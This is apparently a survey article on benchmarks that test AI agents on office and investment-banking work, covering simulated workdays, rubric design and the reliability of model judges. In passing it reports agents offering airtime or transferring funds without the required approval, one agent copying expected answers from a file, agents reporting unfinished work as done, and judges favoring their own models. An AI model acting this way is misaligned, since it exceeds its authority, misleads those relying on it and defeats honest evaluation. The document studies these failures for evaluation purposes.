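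In one task, the agent works as a television programming director. A network broadcast has displaced a local show, along with an advertiser's slot. The agent has to update the listings, pass on the new schedule, and keep the newsroom and control room informed. It is not allowed to offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The agent could learn this from the advertiser's contract, which is in its files. GPT-6.2 Astra did the task three times. On one day it passed every check, and on the other two it offered the airtime without permission. On one of those two days it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

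### How a CoworkerBench day runs

The agent starts the day with a job title, a name, an email address and a folder of the material any new hire would get, but no assigned task. It finds some work already waiting in its inbox, and coworkers send the rest during the day. The simulated day has to be eventful enough to be realistic, but every agent must face the same situation.

It does this first by controlling the clock, which moves only when the agent acts. Each turn takes 30 simulated seconds, however long the model actually runs. An agent can take at most 200 turns, or 100 minutes of a simulated day that typically lasts eight hours. The rest of the time passes when the agent chooses to wait, either for a set period or until something new arrives. A missed deadline therefore usually means the agent did things in the wrong order or waited too long.

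A simulated coworker acts only when a message or change from the agent reaches them, or when the task's script calls on them. Messages between coworkers don't trigger a turn, because two models could otherwise keep replying to each other indefinitely. The recipient reads them the next time something else prompts a turn. Coworkers take a median of 12 minutes to notice a message, and their turns take no simulated time.

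Suppose the agent, playing an analyst, emails the controller at 10:00 to ask which of two revenue figures is final. It spends ten turns on another file, which moves the clock to 10:05, and then waits for the next message. If nothing else happens, the clock jumps to 10:12, when the controller notices the email and replies. But if the script has the finance chief send a new exchange rate at 10:10, that message arrives first and ends the wait. The agent then has to decide whether to deal with the exchange rate or keep waiting for the controller.

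The script contains everything that must happen regardless of what the models playing the coworkers generate. Across the 100 tasks, it has 95 events in the world and 422 points where a coworker speaks first. Most happen at a fixed time, but a few are triggered by something the agent does, such as sending a second email to the finance chief. About a third of the coworkers' scripted openings have fixed wording. For the rest, the script gives the coworker a purpose and the model writes the words. The model also writes every reply.

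Each coworker also has rules that are never shown to the model playing it. Under one rule, a manager must not agree before 10:30 to leave a dashboard unchanged. Barres and colleagues write the coworker's instructions so that it should follow the rule, then check after the run whether it did. This lets them detect a coworker that gives in too early without scripting its replies.

After the run, software voids it if a scripted event that was due didn't happen, a fixed line went out with different words, or a coworker lost a turn. A voided run doesn't count as a pass or a failure. If a coworker breaks one of their hidden rules, the software only flags it, so runs with broken rules can still count. In a study of 798 graded runs, 23 contained a broken rule that could have affected a check.

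This kind of check addresses part of the problem that Bank-World had with Marcus, whose unplanned approval went into the record like any other message. The tradeoff is a somewhat artificial office, where coworkers can't talk to each other while the agent works and nobody can hold a live meeting. In a bank, an associate and a vice president might meet in the corridor, change the plan for a deck, and tell the analyst an hour later. CoworkerBench can script the message to the analyst, but it doesn't simulate the discussion that led to it.

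Barres and colleagues also require every check to point to something in the agent's world that the agent could have used to learn what to do. They added this rule after finding many draft checks that penalized an agent for not knowing things nobody had told it. Before using a task, they run a correct version of the day, which must pass every check. They also run about seven deliberately wrong versions, which must fail the checks written to catch them.

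### How agents did on CoworkerBench

Barres and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran every task three times. A run must pass all of its 1 to 19 checks to count as a pass. These are some of the results at the highest effort tested, as percentages of tasks.

| Model | Passed on a single run | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three times |
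|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3 | 81.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 35.0 | 50.0 | 22.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 | 17.7 | 35.5 | 5.4 |

The middle column overstates how well the agents would do in practice, because an employer can't pick the best of three versions of a day's work after the emails have gone out. In half of the tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra passed on some runs and failed on others, it took a prohibited action in at least one run.

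Averaged over the eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones. A technical check is one the agent can pass alone with what it has. An organizational check depends on the agent's relationship to other people, such as whose approval it needs.

| Kind of check | Number | Passed, all models (%) | Passed, three strongest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 238 | 92.8 | 96.1 |
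| Organizational, except discretion and fairness | 254 | 76.3 | 89.2 |
| Discretion and fairness | 74 | 61.3 | 74.1 |

Some checks test discretion, such as whether the agent keeps a confidence or raises a colleague's mistake in private. Agents often failed by refusing to reveal something while hinting at what it was. In banking, a hint that a listed company is about to receive an offer can be as damaging as saying so.

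At higher reasoning effort, agents' failures fell by 30% on checks that require an action but by only 10% on checks that forbid one. General ability was also a poor guide to whether a model kept information confidential. Pass rates on confidentiality checks had a correlation of 0.30 with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 0.87 for all other checks. The 0.30 figure is based on only 36 checks and 15 models.

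Agents failed many checks because they managed their time badly. In 573 of the failed checks, the agent had waited past a deadline it knew about. In another 450, it had stopped work hours before the end of the day, so later questions went unanswered. An agent that receives only one request and returns one file can't make these mistakes.

The overall pass rates are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of office days. Barres and colleagues kept 100 of the 3,354 candidate tasks that coding agents generated, and at least one of four models had failed each of the 100 at least once. Three of those four models are among the eleven in the results. Human reviewers found the model judge slightly lenient, though, which would raise the scores. Changing the model that played the coworkers made no detectable difference to pass rates. Professionals who tried the same days on a much faster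 clock did worse than the best agents.

These tests don't measure whether an agent can build a merger model. Only 20 of the 100 tasks in CoworkerBench use spreadsheets, and the tasks are designed to be hard in other ways. The scores are most useful as a warning that BankerToolBench and DeepFinance set hard technical work but don't test whether an agent misleads people, annoys them or promises them something too early.

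### Updates while the agent works

A test with a clock can change the task after the agent has started. In Gaia2, a 2026 benchmark that isn't tied to any occupation, the environment keeps changing while the model generates text, so an agent that takes too long can miss the moment to act. Barres and colleagues cite a Gaia2 result in which one model's score on time-sensitive scenarios rose from 0.0% to 34.4% once the testers removed the delay from generating text.

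A slow assistant would miss deadlines, so Gaia2's approach makes sense for comparing products. It is less suitable for comparing models' judgment, because a busy server can lower the score. CoworkerBench's fixed 30 seconds removes the server's effect, but also any penalty for being slow.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties and also runs a project across several departments, parts of which only colleagues can complete. New events arrive during the day, so the agent must reprioritize without dropping work it has started. According to Barres et al., the simulated colleagues speak lines written in advance, which leaves them less room to depart from the script than in CoworkerBench. Software checks the business results, the timing and any forbidden actions, and the agent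 passes the day only if it completes every required duty and takes no forbidden action.

Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. The best agents can therefore get through a changing workday more often than not, but thirteen of the eighteen models passed fewer than 20% of the days.

Milsom's tasks and Rupawalla's Bank-World are set entirely in finance, but neither covers deals. Milsom's tasks are for a wealth manager's assistant, and Bank-World covers loans, payments, collateral and trusts. TheAgentCompany and CoworkerBench include finance jobs among many others. The pass rules and models below differ too much to rank the results, but the figures give an idea of the range.

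| Benchmark | Kind of work | Simulated people | Best share of tasks fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany (2024) | Software company, with some finance tasks | Colleagues on chat | 24% |
| Bank-World, tasks with Marcus | Commercial banking | One manager | 44.0% |
| CoworkerBench | 60 occupations | About five active per task | 68.2% |
| ORGWorld | General company operations | 15 per workday | 69.6% |
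| SWE-CoWork | Software development | 26 in the organization | Under 8% |

### When the change affects finished work

A changed input is harder to handle than a new task that arrives in the afternoon, because the agent may already have used the old value in several places. Live formulas update the workbook, as in the cut-down Corliss valuation, but the agent still has to find the old value in the slide and the memo, check whether the recommendation still holds, and write to anyone who received the earlier figure.

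The analyst first has to work out which parts of the original instruction still apply. In Bank-World, Marcus may change an amount or a recipient while other obligations remain, such as copying in a colleague or keeping a hold on some funds. An agent that treats the new message as replacing the whole instruction will drop those obligations, while one that treats it as a small correction may fail to update every document containing the old amount.

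The date of a change can matter too. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a simulated workplace where agents have to find tasks themselves, records the period when facts hold so that its software can determine what was true on any date. In one example, a research lab finishes three training runs and then introduces a rule that staff may compare runs only if those runs used the same data. A comparison that was acceptable before the rule may no longer be acceptable.

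Rupawalla ran four models on Bank-World, eight times per task. In a task called Market Street, the agent receives an amendment partway through and has to carry it into every affected record and instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 did so in all eight attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in seven, and GPT-6.1 Sol in four. An agent can carry a change through and still fail the task. GPT-6.1 Sol failed Market Street in all eight attempts, including the four in which it had updated everything. In another task, Grok 4.7 carried the new payment instructions into every required document in seven of eight attempts but got the calculation wrong in all eight.

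An approval can also go out of date when the amount changes. In one attempt, Gemini 4 Argon requested a revised approval, found that the request was still pending, and transferred $51,800 although the bank had authorized only $43,650. In another attempt at the same task, it waited. Rupawalla examined nine tasks for this kind of failure and found it in 41 of the 255 attempts in which an agent made a payment. None of the 41 failures came from Grok 4.7.

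The four models fully passed between 36.5% and 44.0% of their attempts on all 25 tasks with Marcus, and between 34.0% and 55.0% on the 25 without him. Because the two sets contain different tasks in different banks, we can't tell from these results how much harder changing instructions make the work. A direct test would give the same agent the same assignment twice, once with the final figures from the start and once with a correction halfway through.

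Partial updates are easy to miss because the part a person reads first may be correct. In one attempt, Grok 4.7 accurately reported that the bank had agreed to waive $138.40 in fees, but didn't update the instructions to the loan-servicing staff, which still allowed a waiver of $250.

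## How are the deliverables graded, and can the grades be trusted?

A grader who read only Grok 4.7's report on the waived fees would have passed the work, because the mistake was in another document. A nine-sheet workbook has many more places where a grader could miss an error. A grade therefore depends on whether the rubric includes the right checks and whether the judge carries them out correctly. Experts write the rubrics, but language models do most of the judging because people are slow. In Kensho's *FrontierFinance*, human graders averaged more than two and a half hours per task.

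### How bankers write a rubric

Lau and colleagues started without fixed criteria and had committees of bankers criticize each other's deliverables and those of AI agents. Different bankers found different flaws in the same file, so the rubrics kept growing. The bankers settled on six categories. The shares below come from 13 tasks that people graded by hand.

| Category | What it covers | Share of criteria |
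|---|---|---|
| Client readiness and presentation | Layout, color coding, names of tabs | 34% |
| Technical correctness | Method, formulas, key figures | 26% |
| Instruction following | Files, assumptions and formats in the request | 17% |
| Transparency and auditability | Sources and stated assumptions | 12% |
| Internal consistency | Names and numbers that match across files | 10% |
| Risk and compliance | Risks, caveats, legal disclaimers | 1% |

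The committees struggled to agree, and their early rubrics for similar tasks differed haphazardly. Lau and colleagues then gave the bankers draft criteria written by a language model, target weights for each category, and a template for each type of task with blanks for the key values. Every buyout rubric, for example, needs figures for EBITDA and debt. Templates make scores on similar tasks easier to compare, but anything missing from a template is likely to be missing from every rubric based on it.

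BankerToolBench's four weights stand for nice to have (1), minor (3), major (5) and critical (10). Presentation has the most criteria, but senior bankers wanted technical correctness to carry the most weight. Written as a formula, the rubric score is:

Score = 100 × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and p is 1 if the work passes that criterion and 0 if it fails. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 produced a valuation of Uber, and Lau and colleagues publish three of the 158 verdicts on it.

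| Criterion | Weight | What the judge found | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every calculated value is a formula | 10 | No formulas in the workbook | 0 |
| Value of the whole business is within 5% of $84.5 billion | 10 | $174.7 billion | 0 |
| Each year's cash counts as arriving mid-year | 5 | Correct | 5 |

On these three criteria alone, the score is 100 × 5/25, or 20. With equal weights it would be 33. On the full rubric, the workbook scored 44.

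Pass-or-fail criteria don't record how serious a failure is. The Uber workbook failed the first criterion because it had no formulas. GPT-5.4's model of the Raytheon merger failed the same criterion, and the judge cited one cell as evidence, Raytheon's net income, which had been typed in as a number. Both workbooks lost ten points, although the cell would take a minute to fix and the Uber workbook would need rebuilding.

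The second criterion has a different problem, which is that the Uber request leaves the growth rate to the analyst. Uber's revenue grew 18% in 2024, but the banker who wrote the reference answer assumed growth of 7% a year and reached an EBITDA of $9.8 billion in 2031. The agent forecast $20.0 billion. Because the request fixes the terminal value at 15 times EBITDA, that difference explains most of the gap between the two valuations. Unless the files supplied with the task narrow the forecast, an analyst could defend a more optimistic view of Uber and still fail a critical criterion.

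The choice of weights has little effect on how the models rank. Lau and colleagues recalculated the results with equal weights, with two steeper or flatter scales, and with each category in turn given triple weight. GPT-5.4 stayed first among the nine models every time, and no model moved by more than one place.

### Three criteria or a hundred and fifty

Lau and colleagues report an average of 150 criteria per task for BankerToolBench. DeepFinance averages 84, and the banking tasks in APEX-Agents average 2.93. The BankerToolBench figure may describe an earlier version. In a random sample of 24 tasks from version 1.1, rubrics had between 67 and 128 criteria, with an average of 103.

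The short rubrics in APEX-Agents suit its short answers. A task that asks for one revised EBITDA figure needs a criterion for that figure and perhaps one or two more. Vidgen and colleagues include only criteria that a complete answer must meet, and a task passes only if the answer meets all of them. The result is easy to interpret, but a nearly correct answer scores the same as no answer.

Long rubrics give partial credit, but the criteria are not independent. In the Corliss task, an agent that overlooks the buyer's right to choose the completion date will get both the price and the division of the money among the shareholders wrong. Hahn and colleagues warn against treating the number of failed checks as the number of separate reasoning mistakes. DeepFinance also gives every criterion the same weight, so a mistake lowers the score more if the rubric happens to include many criteria about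 its consequences.

In FrontierFinance, finance professionals wrote rubrics with 5 to 11 categories, scored in levels rather than as pass or fail. Workbooks that use the wrong filings or have no formulas fail before this scoring begins. For the rest, points depend on how much effort a person would need to fix the mistake. That principle addresses the problem with the typed cell, though Krumdick and colleagues don't always follow it. In the buyout rubric, a model earns 50 points if every reference clearly identifies its source and period. It earns only 20 if one label is imprecise but the intended source is still clear, although the label would be quick to fix.

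### What an agent judge can see in a spreadsheet

Converting a deliverable to text for an ordinary model judge usually removes the formulas and can also remove colors, slide layout, and links between sheets.

BankerToolBench uses an agent judge called Gandalf. Gandalf starts after the tested agent has finished and works on a copy of the files, so it can't alter what it grades. It has the same software and financial data as the tested agent, plus a guide to banking conventions. For each criterion, it selects which files to open and what code to run, then gives a verdict with its reasons and evidence.

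Gandalf ran a script to count the formulas in the Uber workbook and found none. On the Raytheon model's balance sheet, it found assets of $162,861 million but liabilities and equity of $161,059 million. It traced the $1,802 million difference to the agent's omission of minority interest, the part of Raytheon's subsidiaries that belongs to other investors. Grading a task this way cost about 50 cents and took just under seven minutes.

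*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much opening the files improves the grades by comparing Gandalf with three other judges on 2,464 criteria from 24 BankerToolBench tasks. Archipelago, the judge from APEX-Agents, reads text extracted from the files. AutoRubric reads only the agent's trajectory, not the files. Agent-as-a-Judge opens the files but follows a fixed sequence of steps.

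The work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that passed everything would be 66.3% accurate without finding a single mistake. Dücker and colleagues therefore use a measure called F1, which they calculate on the failures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and precision is the share of its reported failures that are real. A judge with 80% recall and 90% precision scores 0.85.

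Gandalf scored 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash as its model. The best of the other judges scored 0.852, at five times the cost. When the judges ran on GPT-5.4 models, Gandalf led by more than 0.12. Archipelago came close to Gandalf on the banking tasks, even though Lau and colleagues say its approach can't check formulas. This is probably because many criteria don't require checking formulas. About 38% of the 2,464 criteria mainly check whether a number matches its source, a section is present or a label is correct, and extracted text is often enough for that.

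An agent judge is still necessary for banking work, because a text judge would make mistakes on some of the most important criteria. A workbook without formulas fails only a few lines of the rubric, but a banker can't use it. Handshake AI also has a conflict of interest in the comparison, since it made the benchmark, Gandalf and the test of the judges. The company has released the banking data and the code, so others can repeat that part of the work.

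### Checking the judges against people

Lau and colleagues tested Gandalf by having two experienced bankers grade deliverables from 13 tasks, with a third person settling their disagreements. Gandalf agreed with the final human verdict on 88.2% of 1,356 criteria, while the two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time.

Some agreement happens by chance, especially when most verdicts are the same. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

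κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gandalf's kappa was 0.76 against the settled verdict, while the two bankers' kappa was 0.69 against each other. Because these comparisons differ, the higher kappa doesn't show that Gandalf is a better grader than a banker. The bankers matched the settled verdict 90.9% and 85.8% of the time, and Gandalf's rate was in between. The bankers' rates are somewhat inflated because their own grades went into the verdict.

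Gandalf's mistakes are lopsided. It correctly passed 93.3% of the criteria that the work met, but it also passed 18.6% of those the work failed. If these rates hold for other deliverables, the share of criteria that Gandalf passes is:

share passed = 0.933 × true share + 0.186 × (1 − true share)

Work that really meets 30% of the criteria would appear to meet 41%, and work that meets 50% would appear to meet 56%. The errors cancel out at about 74%. Above that, Gandalf's scores are slightly too low, so work that meets 90% would appear to meet 86%. A real difference of ten points between two agents would shrink to about seven and a half. This calculation ignores the weights and assumes that Gandalf has the same error rates for every agent, but it suggests that low scores on BankerToolBench are, if anything, too high.

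The false passes were most common in instruction following, where Gandalf passed 39.6% of the failures, compared with 13.2% in technical correctness. Gandalf is therefore more likely to miss an ignored part of the request than a wrong figure.

These errors probably don't change which models lead. Lau and colleagues ran 500 simulations that added further errors at the measured rates. GPT-5.4 came first and GPT-5.2 second in all of them, and only the order of third to fifth place changed. But the simulations used the same error rates for every model, so they can't show whether the judge favors a particular one.

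Vidgen and colleagues tested the judge for APEX-Agents on three models' answers to each of 60 tasks. They compared its 747 verdicts with those of human experts. The judge got 736 right, or 98.5%, wrongly passing seven criteria and wrongly failing four. The experts had failed 71.6% of the criteria, so a judge that failed everything would have been right that often. Even so, the counts give a kappa of about 0.96, much higher than Gandalf's.

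For FrontierFinance, Krumdick and colleagues compared whole scores instead of individual verdicts. The correlation between human scores and those from their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. The difference probably overstates how much the rubric helped, because someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions the judge used when it had no rubric. The human graders were also less experienced than the people who wrote the rubric. Trained data annotators graded the agents' financial models, and a finance analyst checked their scorecards. A finance expert graded the models built by people.

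A correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. A judge that added 20 points to every human score would have a perfect correlation of 1. Krumdick and colleagues found that their judge consistently overestimated the agents' work compared with the human grades. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% on all 25 tasks, while human graders gave it 70.9% on the ten they examined, though the different sets of tasks could explain part of that gap.

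| Benchmark | Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | Judge and bankers, by criterion | 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks | 88.2% agreement, kappa 0.76 |
| APEX-Agents | Judge and experts, by criterion | 747 verdicts from 60 tasks | 98.5% agreement, kappa about 0.96 |
| FrontierFinance | Judge and human graders, by total score | Ten tasks | Correlation 0.627 |
| BIGFINANCEBENCH | Two model judges, on final answers | 928 questions, three runs each | Kappa 0.95 to 0.97 |
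| DeepFinance | None published | – | – |

The last column is not a fair ranking of the judges, because they checked different kinds of work. Checking whether a message contains the right price-to-earnings ratio is much easier than checking whether every formula in a merger model works, and only a third of the APEX-Agents sample came from banking. The BIGFINANCEBENCH result shows that two models agree with each other, but they could share the same misunderstanding of accounting. Agreement between humans also varies. In Dücker and colleagues' newer sample, two practicing bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82, compared with 84.6% agreement in the earlier test. The bankers, the deliverables and the version of the rubrics may all have contributed to the difference.

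The same error rate also has different effects on different benchmarks. Gandalf would make about twelve mistakes on a rubric with 104 criteria, the average number in its test, but each would change the score only slightly. The judge for APEX-Agents errs on about 1.5% of criteria, so it would make a mistake on roughly one in 23 banking tasks with three criteria, and a single mistake can turn a pass into a fail. Vidgen and colleagues advise caution about differences of less than one percentage point between agents.

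### Should the judge see how the agent got there?

BankerToolBench and APEX-Agents grade the end result of the agent's work. Gandalf examines the final state of the environment, including the files and the agent's reply, according to its documentation, *Gandalf the Grader*. The judge used by Vidgen et al. receives the answer and a log of changed files. Hahn et al. and Wang et al. also use the agent's trajectory in grading.

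Hahn and colleagues argue that two analysts can reach the same number even when one has relied on completely wrong assumptions. A software company can test whether a program works, and if it passes, how the programmer got there matters less. Finance has no equivalent tests, so a managing director has to trust each assumption behind a valuation. An error that happened to cancel out this time may not cancel out after the price changes. Hahn and colleagues criticize Halluminate's due-diligence benchmark because Halluminate studies agents' trajectories but leaves them out of the score.

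An agent can also produce a good file without doing the work. Scale AI describes an agent that skipped the analysis for two financial risk reports and copied the expected answers from a file it found. The output passed, and only the record of the agent's steps could reveal the copying.

Wang and colleagues have the more detailed method for grading a trajectory. For BIGFINANCEBENCH, 52 finance experts wrote the questions and 12 reviewers checked them. The rubrics contain 15,656 criteria weighted from 1 to 10, or about 17 per question. Each criterion must be a yes-or-no check on one idea, give an exact value and period, and be clear enough for a judge to apply without reading the others.

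One question is about annual recurring revenue at the online-course company Udemy. The agent has to project next year's figure if customers renew at the rate of Udemy's large customers and new customers bring in $25 million. The rubric follows the calculation:

- Find the current revenue of $527.20 million and the 97% renewal rate.
- Multiply them to get $511.38 million.
- Add $25 million to get $536.38 million.
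- Subtract the current revenue to get an increase of $9.18 million, or 1.74%.

The final percentage is worth about a third of the points. An agent that used the wrong renewal rate would lose those points and several others, but it could still earn points for the starting revenue, the $25 million and the method of adding new customers. The two judges look for these steps in the agent's messages, tool calls, calculations and answer, but they can't see the model's private reasoning.

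The strongest argument for grading only the output is that a banker receives a file, not a log of the agent's commands. A reviewer can check the reasoning in the file if it shows its sources, assumptions and formulas. If those are missing, the colleague who has to use the workbook isn't helped by the agent having taken sensible steps. Good analysts may also order their work or calculate intermediate figures differently, so a judge that expects particular steps could penalize a valid approach.

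Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling authors to include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would want it in any perfect answer. They didn't test whether experts agreed at that rate. The trajectory can also mislead a judge because it contains the agent's account of its work. Agents sometimes report unfinished work as done, as they did in Xuan's software experiment. In Dücker and colleagues' comparison, AutoRubric, which had only the trajectory, did well on a separate set of personal-productivity tasks but fell behind on the banking tasks.

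In practice, the two sides differ less than the argument suggests. Hahn and colleagues publish nine of the 136 criteria for Corliss, three each for output, workflow and judgment. Eight of the nine start with "The workbook", and the ninth is about a row in it. For example, a judge with only the workbook could apply the workflow criterion on reconciling revenue. BankerToolBench has similar criteria under transparency and auditability.

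Grading the derivation changes some results. Across ten models on BIGFINANCEBENCH, rubric scores were about 16 percentage points higher on average than the share of correct final answers. The two measures put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order, so a bank that only wants to know which agent is better would usually get the same answer from either. In one of the exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on final answers but 2.3 points lower on the rubric. The trajectory is more useful for finding out where an agent went wrong and whether it cheated.

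For spreadsheet work, then, it makes sense to score the deliverable and use the trajectory to investigate suspicious results. Rubrics should require the file to show its sources and assumptions, since a judge can't audit reasoning that isn't there.

### Judges that favor their own models

Language models tend to grade their own work generously, even when they use a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures how often each judge passes criteria that the work failed. It then divides the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for work from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of the failed criteria in its own work and 10% in work from unrelated models, the ratio is 1.5.

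The first tests used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas. In the test of written instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio of 1 or more, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. On programming tasks, most judges clearly favored their own output, and GPT-5's ratio was about 20. However, GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly, so that ratio reflects a small number of errors. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.54, so some judges graded their own output more harshly than that of others. Self-preference still moved some models' scores by up to ten points.

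Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't remove an AI judge's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that naming the model changed this bias by only about 8%. Judges also favored answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own.

This matters for the banking tests because their judges often come from the same companies as the agents. BankerToolBench uses Gemini 3 Flash Preview to run Gandalf, and two of the nine models it tested are Gemini models. Lau and colleagues tried other models in Gandalf and found similar accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly ahead at 89.5%. But a judge can be accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes in favor of models from its own family.

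Gemini 3 Flash judged APEX-Agents and also came first in the original results. Vidgen and colleagues expected little self-preference because the judge didn't see trajectories and the criteria were specific. They checked 84 verdicts on Gemini 3 Flash's own answers and found one false pass, a rate of 1.2%. With so few verdicts, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Pombal and colleagues' evidence also weakens the argument that specific criteria limit self-preference, though there is little room for leniency when the answer is a single number.

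In FrontierFinance, Krumdick and colleagues found significant bias when Sonnet 4.6 graded its own work, so they left the model out of one analysis. Sonnet had ranked its own work slightly above that of the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues average the scores given by two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The two agreed closely on final answers but differed on partial credit. The differences did not fit the pattern expected from self-preference, since the Opus judge gave 1.9 points more to its own model and 5.3 points more to GPT-5.5 than the Gemini judge did. GPT-5.5 ranked first with the Opus judge and third with the Gemini judge, so the choice of judge can change the ranking when models score this closely.

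### When bankers disagree

A grader that perfectly imitated one banker would still sometimes disagree with another. Lau and colleagues asked 21 bankers to evaluate work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected 172 evaluations. The bankers rated each deliverable without using the rubrics. They judged how close it was to something they would send to a superior, whether they would work from it or start again, and how likely it was to cause a bad outcome.

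When one banker gave a deliverable one of the better ratings, a second banker agreed well under half the time. The ratings weren't random, though, because the second banker was 3.68 times as likely to think a deliverable needed light edits at most when the first thought so as when the first had rated it lower. Lau and colleagues used these ratings to set their bar of 80 points for acceptable work, so the bar reflects a standard that bankers often disagree about.

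Bankers agree much more often about individual criteria than about whole deliverables. It is easier to agree on whether a balance sheet balances than on whether a model is ready to send. A rubric makes grading more consistent by splitting it into narrower questions, but someone still has to decide which questions to include and how to weight them.

A blind comparison of two deliverables avoids that decision. Lau and colleagues showed bankers two deliverables for the same task without naming the models, and asked which had better formatting, which was more accurate and which was better overall. The table shows how often, excluding ties, the bankers preferred GPT-5.4, the model with the higher average rubric score.

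| Comparison | Formatting | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | 100.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) | 51.7% | 82.6% | 75.9% |

The first result is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy because the two models' average scores were about 27 points apart. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were only about five points apart, and the bankers still preferred the higher-scoring model in 22 of 29 decisions (75.9%). With so few decisions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 88%. The study compares models' average scores with bankers' choices, so it doesn't establish that the rubric picks the better file on any particular task.

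The even split on formatting partly reflects the weights, which favor technical correctness, but it also shows a weakness of blind comparisons. When Lau and colleagues later asked the bankers about criteria they might have forgotten, many admitted they had missed critical checks, such as whether the spreadsheet's key values were formulas or typed numbers.

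## How well do the best agents score?

Agents have improved fastest on banking tasks that mostly end in a short answer. On the banking part of APEX-Agents, the best pass rate rose from 27.3% in January 2026 to 71.3% in September. Longer assignments are still much harder. In November, the best agent on DeepFinance met 57.6% of the criteria. The best agent on DAYJOB: Finance, a companion to Surge AI's tax benchmark, scored 42.5%, up from 23.8% for the previous version of the same model. The BankerToolBench results from April include no model newer than GPT-5.4, so they describe the agents of early 2026.

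| Published in 2026 | Benchmark | Best agent | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | APEX-Agents, banking tasks | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | Pass rate | 27.3% |
| April | BankerToolBench | GPT-5.4 | Rubric score | 58.1% |
| April | BankerToolBench | GPT-5.4 | Pass rate | 16% |
| June | BIGFINANCEBENCH | Best of ten agents | Rubric score | 58.8% |
| September | APEX-Agents, banking tasks | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Pass rate | 71.3% |
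| September | APEX-Agents, banking tasks | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Rubric score | 77.1% |
| November 5 | DeepFinance | GPT-6 Astra | Rubric score | 57.6% |
| November 19 | Finance Agent v2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Accuracy | 69.47% |
| Late November | DAYJOB: Finance | Claude Opus 5.5 | Probably a pass rate | 42.5% |

### From January to June

In the January results from Vidgen and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tied for first on the banking tasks, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 26.7%. The two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, passed hardly any, with GPT-OSS-120B at 2.7% and Kimi K2 Thinking at 1.2%.

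In April, Lau and colleagues published results for nine models on BankerToolBench. The table shows the rubric scores for four of them, taken from The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*.

| Model | Rubric score | Pass rate | Tasks with every critical criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.6% | 10% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2% | 9% | 1% |
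| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |

An agent passes a task if its work scores above 80 on the rubric. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 4.5 points on the rubric but passes 60% more tasks, because the pass rate depends only on how many files score above 80. When Lau and colleagues counted a task only if all three runs passed, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell to 13%. Gemini gained 24 points from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, while Claude Opus gained less than one point from 4.5 to 4.6.

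If Gandalf's measured error rates hold for GPT-5.4's files, its 58.1% corresponds to a true share of about 53%. This again ignores the weights.

The bankers who rated work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have sent none of it as it stood. They thought 13% needed light edits, 19% moderate edits and 41% major rework, and that the remaining 27% was unusable. They were more positive about whether the files would save them work, and in 69% of cases they would have built on them. Lau and colleagues calculated GPT-5.4's 16% pass rate from rubric scores, although The Decoder describes it as the bankers' own verdict.

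In June, Wang and colleagues reported a best rubric score of 58.8% on BIGFINANCEBENCH. The experts who wrote its questions had tested each one on several leading agents and recorded how the agents failed. Reviewers then kept questions that were hard because they required reasoning or specialist knowledge, and rejected those that only combined many simple look-ups. The score is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would fail an ordinary research question.

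### From September to November

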